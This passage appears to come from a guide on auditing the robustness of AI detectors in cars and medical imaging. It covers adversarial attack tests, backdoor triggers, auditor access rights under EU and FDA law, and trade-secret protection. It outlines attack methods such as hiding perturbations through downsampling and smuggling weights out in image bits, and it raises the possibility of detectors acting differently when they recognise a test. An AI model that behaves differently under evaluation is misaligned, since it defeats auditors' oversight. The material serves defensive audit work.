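| Shuffled attack pattern | 178 of 200 (89%) | 716 of 800 (89.5%) |
| Attack that hides nodules | 60 of 200 (30%) | Not tested |
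| Attack that creates nodules | Not tested | 320 of 800 (40%) |

Separate figures for sensitivity and specificity matter because missed disease and false alarms harm patients differently. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the overall success rate was 69.1%, but removing a cancer changed the software's answer in 42 of 44 cases, while adding one did so in 209 of 319. The overall rate was closer to the second result because the study included more healthy women. For a detector, the assessor should also check that the flag is on the right spot and count false flags per scan.

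The invented figures allow a rough comparison of the harm from half-dose scans and from the attack. If hospitals scan 30% of patients at half the dose, then of 1,000 patients with nodules, 300 get the noisier scan, and the software misses 18 more of them than it would at full dose. The attack lowers sensitivity by 60 percentage points, so an attacker would have to alter the scans of 30 patients with nodules to cause 18 additional misses.

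#### The reader study

Radiologists can't read every version of every scan, so the assessor should show them only the worst ordinary shift and the worst attack. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* offers a simple design. Six doctors first checked an X-ray for a collapsed lung without help and recorded their answer. They then saw the software's output for the same X-ray and gave a final diagnosis.

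An assessor could test this by showing readers original and altered scans in random order, never both versions of a scan in the same session. Readers shouldn't know how many scans are altered. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* withheld this number from its four radiologists. But those radiologists judged whether each image was real, and an assessor should ask for a diagnosis, because that determines the patient's treatment.

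Suppose the readers find 85 of 100 nodules in altered scans without help, and 78 after seeing that the software has flagged only 30. The software's errors have then reduced the number of nodules they find by seven. The effect in a hospital may be larger, since these readers committed to an answer before they saw the software's. Testers could measure how much this matters by having a second group see the software's flags from the start.

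### Are attack tests a distraction in medicine?

There is a serious case that adversarial attacks distract assessors from more important problems. An intruder who can alter scans can also delete them, swap two patients' files or hold the whole archive to ransom, without knowing anything about neural networks. The eight commercial products also missed 29% of abnormal cases on ordinary images, and assessors who spend time on attacks have less time to find out why.

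Delaying the use of AI can also lead to deaths. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study of 463,094 women, found that radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, compared with 5.7 without it. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so it may not account for the whole difference. But if it finds even one additional cancer per 2,000 women, it would be hard to justify withholding it because of an attack that nobody has seen in a hospital.

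The argument that attackers would choose easier crimes works best for intruders who want to cause chaos, because a deleted scan is quickly noticed. It works less well for fraud, because a clinic that wants an insurer's software to approve a treatment needs the scan to look genuine. A faint change that affects only the software would suit the clinic better than a swapped file. Bortsova and colleagues cite an estimate that fraud and error cost about 6% of world health spending, so the motive is plausible even without a documented case.

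Attack tests can also take less than a month. They use the same scans, threshold and reference diagnoses as the ordinary tests, and Wang and colleagues needed only minutes to compute their pattern. The reader study is the expensive part, but most products need one anyway.

An assessor should therefore test ordinary shifts first and spend most of the time on them. A short attack test is probably enough for software that only flags scans a radiologist will read anyway. Software that approves payments or removes scans from the radiologist's list needs a much more thorough attack test, because a clinician may never see the images it gets wrong.

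## What access do auditors need to test detectors effectively?

An auditor needs only the finished product and a track to find out how a car behaves in rain. A thorough search for the worst failure within a perturbation budget also requires the model's gradients, and a search for planted triggers requires its weights and training data. European law lets assessors obtain much of this access, though for medical devices only as a last resort. American law gives the FDA no specific right to a model's weights. Trade secrets are a fair concern, but manufacturers can provide most of this access while keeping the model on their premises.

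### Matching access to the question

The table lists the minimum access an auditor needs to answer each question. An auditor with less access can still run a test, but can only answer a narrower question.

| Audit question | Least sufficient access | Why less isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| How does the car behave in rain? | Black-box: the product and a track | Stored images leave out the radar, the tracker and the brakes |
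| At what fog density does the detector start to miss pedestrians? | Black-box: a way to submit images | A tester on a track can't set the fog density |
| Could an attacker without the weights cause failures? | Black-box: many queries | A few queries say little about a patient attacker |
| Which component caused a failure? | Grey-box: timed output from the detector, tracker and planner | The car's behaviour reveals only the end result |
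| What is the worst failure within a budget? | Gradients through the whole perception system | A search without gradients can miss most failures of a hardened model |
| Can the auditor prove that no input within the budget causes a failure? | White-box: the weights | An attack can find failures but can't rule them out |
| Did somebody plant a trigger? | White-box and outside-the-box: the weights and the training data | The weights may reveal a trigger but not its origin |
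| Is the tested version the one on sale? | Outside-the-box: build records, plus a product bought on the open market | Two versions can agree on every test image and differ elsewhere |

The auditor doesn't need a copy of the model to answer the two questions about a budget. Casper and colleagues use "de facto white-box access" to mean that the auditor can run any computation on the model but can't copy its parameters. A gradient attack works just as well with this access, and so does a verification tool if it runs on the manufacturer's computer.

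To find planted triggers, auditors need access to both the training data and the finished detector, because neither is enough alone. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the same training data can produce many different models, depending on the architecture and the training settings. Finding a suspicious sticker in the data therefore doesn't prove that the finished detector responds to it. Even with both kinds of access, auditors can't be sure of finding every trigger. Fernández Llorca and colleagues call detecting such backdoors an open research question and suggest trying several methods that rely on different assumptions.

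The answer to the last question in the table can invalidate all the others. Developers usually train a detector with 32-bit numbers and then convert it to 8-bit numbers so that it runs faster on the car's chip. The conversion slightly changes the detector's confidence scores. If a pedestrian's score falls from 0.402 to 0.397 and the threshold is 0.4, the converted detector misses a person whom the original found.

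An auditor may receive the 32-bit version of a detector to compute attacks, because rounding makes the 8-bit version's gradients useless. The auditor should still count failures on the 8-bit version, which is the one that runs in the car. Build records, which document the code, data and settings behind each software version, show how the two are related. To check the 8-bit file, the auditor can compare its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes, with the hash of the file in a car from a dealer.

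### What detectors in particular require

Auditors may need more access to test a detector than to test an image classifier, because a detector runs more software between receiving the image and producing its output.

The auditor needs the raw boxes and scores as well as the final list of detections. For a 640-by-640-pixel image, a detector from the widely used YOLOv8 family proposes 8,400 boxes, and perhaps ten remain after filtering. With the raw scores, the auditor can direct the attack at every box that could replace the one around the pedestrian. The raw scores also reveal near misses. If the threshold is 0.40 and an attack lowers the best remaining box from 0.90 to 0.41, the final list still contains the pedestrian, but a slightly stronger attack would probably remove it. The auditor should still count failures on the final list, because the rest of the car uses only that list.

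To test the car's own computer, the auditor needs an interface that can feed it stored or altered recordings as if they came from the sensors. Camera images alone may not be enough. If the auditor injects images of a pedestrian while the car is parked in an empty garage, the radar detects nothing there, and the software may discard the pedestrian. The interface therefore has to accept matching data for all the sensors, along with the car's speed.

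A recording doesn't change in response to the car, however. If the car brakes, the next image still shows the pedestrian approaching at the original speed. Injecting recordings therefore works for testing perception, but testing the car's behaviour requires a simulator or a track. Manufacturers also have good reason to disable the interface in cars they sell, because an intruder could use it too. If they do, the auditor has to test a special unit and confirm that it differs from the sold version only in this interface. Medical software is simpler to test, because an auditor can submit an altered scan file in the normal way.

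Auditors need the preprocessing code because an attack has to work after the image has been processed. For example, a product might shrink camera images from 1,280 by 1,280 pixels to 640 by 640. If it averages each block of four pixels, all four influence the result equally. If it keeps one pixel from each block and discards the other three, an attacker needs to alter only the pixels it keeps, and the network receives the full change even though three quarters of the original image is untouched. An auditor who attacks the small image directly won't notice how well the attack can be hidden in the large one.

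An auditor testing a car should be able to switch its tracker on and off. Suppose an attack makes the detector miss a pedestrian for at least one frame in 60 of 100 clips, but with the tracker on, the planner loses the pedestrian in only 12. The tracker therefore compensates for 48 of the failures, and the auditor can examine what the other 12 have in common. The detector may have missed the pedestrian in those clips for longer than the tracker remembers an object it can no longer see. The auditor needs both settings because testing only with the tracker on would hide the 48 failures it compensates for, while testing only with it off would exaggerate the danger.

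Finally, the auditor needs the exact version and settings of every component, including the rule for removing duplicate boxes.

### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more than black-box access, even if outsiders will only ever use the product as a black box. One reason is that more access allows stronger attacks. Another is that an auditor who sees only the final output can't test a filter separately from the network behind it, and learns little about why a failure occurred. A developer who knows the test can also adjust the output for the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

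Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least black-box access. They compare it to crash-testing a car, while having the model's weights is like being able to inspect every component too. Documents about the training data, training procedure or architecture are not enough, because they fit many possible models and so can't show an auditor how the finished one behaves. Black-box tests are also cheaper, need less expertise and work on products with different architectures. Wider access can weaken a company's competitive advantage or help attackers exploit weaknesses.

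For cars, Fernández Llorca and colleagues insist on white-box access and want a trustworthy, independent third party to carry out the audit confidentially. But they warn that white-box attacks can create a false sense of security if the auditor doesn't adapt them to the model.

These positions differ mainly on whether to spend limited money on a standard test for many products or on a deeper test of fewer. Cen and Alur recommend adding other information where black-box access leaves blind spots. But they think full access to the development process is often unnecessary, because an audit method that has to work for many products can't be tailored to each one.

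The access auditors need depends on the claim they are testing. Cen and Alur's main example is a New York City law on hiring software, under which auditors compare how often the software selects people from different groups. These rates are averages over typical applicants, and auditors can measure them well with queries. A detector's accuracy in ordinary rain is a similar average. Robustness, however, depends on the worst permitted change, and the black-box searches on hardened classifiers found well under half as many failures as the white-box attack. A standard black-box test is therefore a sensible requirement for every detector, but a manufacturer that claims resistance to attacks should also have to provide gradients.

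Black-box audits may not show how a car behaves on the road, although Cen and Alur say the results of such audits are guaranteed to reflect how an AI system would behave in practice. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and reduced emissions only during the test. A detector could in principle switch to more cautious settings when it recognises a standard test dummy. Varying the dummies makes this harder, but only an inspection of the software can show whether the detector is programmed to do this.

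#### Who has to prove what?

Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption. Suppose a manufacturer claims at least 90% accuracy in heavy rain, and the detector gets 91% of 500 images right. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 88.5% to 93.5%. The detector passes if the authority presumes the claim is true until the evidence contradicts it, but fails if the manufacturer has to prove the claim, because the true accuracy could well be below 90%.

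The burden of proof determines who is at a disadvantage when auditors lack access. If the authority presumes that a detector is robust until an auditor finds failures, the manufacturer benefits from withholding the detector's gradients, because the auditor will find fewer failures without them. If the manufacturer has to show that the detector withstands a strong attack, it can't get approval while withholding them. The French project PRISSMA took the second approach when it proposed that a component nobody may inspect can't go into the vehicle. An authority that did the same would probably have far fewer disputes about access.

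### What practitioners say

The survey by Owotogbe and colleagues, which ran in July and August 2026, asked 128 practitioners to rate 43 proposed requirements for robustness audits. Several concerned access and evidence:

| Proposed requirement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define what access the audit requires | 79.7% | 14.1% | 6.3% |
| Include an independent review | 75.8% | 20.3% | 3.9% |
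| Log the evidence needed to diagnose failures | 84.4% | 10.9% | 4.7% |
| Document risks, evidence and conclusions | 86.7% | 7.0% | 6.3% |

These figures show broad support, but no special concern about access. Across all 43 requirements, 81.2% of the ratings were positive, slightly more than for the access requirement. Respondents were asked whether an audit should define the access it requires, not how much access that should be. Someone who thinks black-box access is enough could agree as readily as someone who wants the weights, so the result doesn't settle how much access auditors need.

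In the survey's written comments, one respondent named unclear access as a practical barrier to audits. Others wanted the requirements to differ between black-box, grey-box and white-box audits, so that an auditor with little access doesn't make claims that only full access could support. Two respondents pointed to components from other companies, which the manufacturer may be unable to inspect. A carmaker that buys its detector from a supplier, for instance, may have only a compiled file and no gradients to give auditors. After the survey, Owotogbe and colleagues added a requirement that auditors identify such components and state how limited access to them restricts the conclusion.

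The respondents' experience was limited. About 40% had spent less than a year on robustness assessment or auditing, another 41% had spent one to three years, and only 42 of the 128 said they had taken part in such an audit or assessment.

### What the law lets assessors see

In its 2024 version, the EU's AI Act gives notified bodies access in stages, which Annex VII sets out:

- Point 4.3 lets the notified body examine the technical documentation. Where relevant and necessary for its task, it also gets full access to the training, validation and test data, if appropriate through a remote interface.
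- Point 4.4 lets it demand more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
- Point 4.5 gives it access to the trained model, including the relevant parameters. It has to make a reasoned request, and all other reasonable means of checking the system must first have proved insufficient.

Article 43(3) of the 2024 version applies these points to AI in products such as medical devices, so a notified body could obtain nearly everything in the access table. But the condition in point 4.5 creates a problem for robustness tests. When a black-box search finds no failures, the result doesn't show whether the search was too weak to find them. If the notified body had to wait for evidence that the search had missed something, it might never get the weights. It should instead be able to base its request on the claim it is testing. If the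 manufacturer claims that its detector withstands the worst change within a budget, the notified body can't test that claim reliably without the weights.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, amended Article 43(3) of the AI Act. Its recitals describe the change to the article's first part as a technical correction that aligns the assessment with providers' duties, but assessors should still cite the amended wording in their requests. The Commission can now also limit some of the Act's duties for products whose own safety laws offer equivalent protection, which could eventually affect medical devices.

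The amendment also lets notified bodies already authorised under product laws assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the AI Act's duties begin to apply to medical devices. A notified body will therefore need its own designation under the AI Act to check compliance with those duties once they apply. If the EU adopts the Commission's separate proposal to treat medical devices like vehicles, the access rights in Annex VII may no longer apply directly to these devices.

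The 2024 version of Article 74 gives the authorities that supervise products after sale full access to the documentation and datasets where they need it. They can demand the source code only if it is necessary for assessing compliance and tests based on the data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient. For a neural network, the source code may be less useful than the weights. The code can describe the layers in a few hundred lines, but the weights are in a separate file, and an auditor can't compute a meaningful gradient without them. Article 74 doesn't mention weights, although point 4.5 of Annex VII explicitly mentions parameters.

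An authority can probably close this gap with its general powers under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's law on market surveillance. These include access to embedded software when needed to check compliance, and a detector's weights are part of that software. The authority can also buy samples under a false identity and reverse-engineer them, which is a good way to check whether the version on sale is the one that was tested.

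#### Vehicles

Under the EU's framework regulation on vehicle approval, approval authorities and technical services get access to the software and algorithms they consider necessary for their work, without having to exhaust every other method first. They can also demand documents that explain the system and how the manufacturer developed it. The regulation doesn't mention weights, but a detector can't run without them, so an authority would have a strong argument for including them.

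The AI Act adds little to auditors' access for now, since it applies to vehicles only indirectly. According to the recitals of the European Union's amending regulation, vehicle laws will later incorporate requirements that correspond to Articles 8 to 15 of the act, but assessors' access rights are in other parts of it. The amendment does allow member states to permit tests of vehicle AI systems under real-world conditions, which could help authorities check a detector on public roads.

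#### The FDA

The FDA has no specific right to a model's internals, such as its weights or gradients, but it does have leverage. A reviewer can ask for more information about a device and put the submission on hold until the manufacturer provides it. Inspectors can visit manufacturing sites and copy records that the manufacturer must keep, though a manufacturer could dispute whether a file of weights counts as such a record.

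The reviewer can avoid this problem by asking for results instead of the model. The manufacturer already has the gradients, so it can run a white-box attack and report how many scans the attack changed. But it has an interest in choosing a weak attack, such as the one that made the detector DETR look robust. The reviewer should therefore specify the attack, the budget and the number of steps, or supply the code. This would be cheaper than a full outside audit, though the FDA would still have to trust that the manufacturer ran the code on the right version and reported every result.

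### Protecting trade secrets and weights

Manufacturers have good reason to be cautious about giving auditors access. A trained detector may have taken years to build, and a competitor would benefit from a copy. Leaked weights would also help attackers, so a careless audit could make cars or patients less safe.

But keeping auditors out doesn't remove these risks. Fernández Llorca and colleagues cite researchers who copied AI components by observing the data passing between hardware parts like those in automated vehicles. They also note that an attacker can copy a model by studying its inputs and outputs, so even black-box access carries some risk. Defences against such copying include limiting queries and rounding the scores. Both would also obstruct an auditor's black-box search, so a manufacturer that uses them should lift them for the audit.

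#### Testing on site

The simplest arrangement is for the auditor to work at the manufacturer's premises, on a computer without an internet connection. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping provides a precedent in vehicle approval, since it lets the manufacturer keep confidential analysis material at its own site as long as assessors can inspect it there. Casper and colleagues compare on-site audits to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries visit nuclear facilities.

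Gradient attacks are fast enough to make such visits practical. If each step takes about as much computation as three queries, 100 steps on each of 1,000 images take as much as 300,000 queries. At 30 queries a second, that is about 2.8 hours, compared with 93 hours for the score-based search described earlier. The auditor could run several attacks in two or three days. Preparation takes longer, but auditors could do much of it off site. Casper and colleagues describe a proposal in which auditors first receive a mock version of the model and data, use it to write and debug their tests, then submit the tests to run on the real model.

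The manufacturer also has to control what the auditor takes away. A detector with 25 million weights fills about 100 megabytes. Somebody could hide a copy of those weights in 1,000 colour images of 640 by 640 pixels, which have room for about 150 megabytes in the least significant bits of their pixel values alone. It is safer to keep the altered images in sealed storage on the manufacturer's site and let the auditor leave with only the code and the results. Another auditor can then visit the site to check the images.

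#### An interface that returns gradients

For remote audits, the manufacturer can offer an interface that accepts an image and returns the gradient but never the weights. The interface needs careful design, because gradients can reveal weights. For example, a toy detector that scores a two-pixel image as 3x₁ − 2x₂ has the gradient (3, −2), so a single query reveals both weights. In a real network, each gradient combines many weights, but someone who collects many gradients may still be able to reconstruct part of the model.

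The interface can return just the signs of the gradients, (+, −) in this example. PGD with an L∞ budget uses only the signs, so the attack works exactly as before, while the auditor learns much less about the weights. Attacks with an L2 budget also need the gradients' relative sizes. For these, the interface could run the whole attack and return only the detector's boxes for the altered image.

The auditor must be able to choose the loss function in whichever version of the interface the manufacturer offers, because a fixed loss could make a model with gradient masking look robust. The interface should also report when a gradient is exactly zero, since this is a sign of masking.

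Casper and colleagues warn that withholding a model's weights is neither necessary nor sufficient for security. Sharing a small subset of the weights is unlikely to do much harm, while some other internal values, such as the products of weights and activations, may be enough to reconstruct the weights. They suggest letting the developer object to a particular request and having someone else decide. For cars, an approval authority could make that decision. Designing an interface that is both flexible and secure is still an open research problem, so on-site testing is safer for a first audit.

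#### Keeping the auditor's secrets too

The auditor also has to keep the test images secret, which is harder in on-site testing because the manufacturer's own computer processes them. The two sides could use a neutral laboratory or a secure computing environment. In a secure environment, the processor decrypts the model and the images only inside a protected part of its memory and releases only the agreed results. Such hardware has had security flaws, so it works best alongside contracts.

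Those contracts could be modelled on financial auditing. Casper and colleagues describe confidentiality training, non-disclosure clauses, terms of engagement that specify what the auditor may see, and legal rules against conflicts of interest. Conflict-of-interest rules are particularly important for vehicles, because the same technical service may test products from competing carmakers. A manufacturer could reasonably insist on named staff who don't work on a competitor's detector for a set period. Casper and colleagues also argue that a developer's own employees may pose a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to hire them.

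If a manufacturer still refuses access, the auditor should state in the report what was unavailable and which claims remain untested. An auditor who could only query the detector might write: "The attacks we tried, with up to 10,000 queries per image, hid fewer than 5% of pedestrians. We did not have access to gradients and make no claim about stronger attacks." An authority can then decide whether that evidence is enough for a self-driving car.
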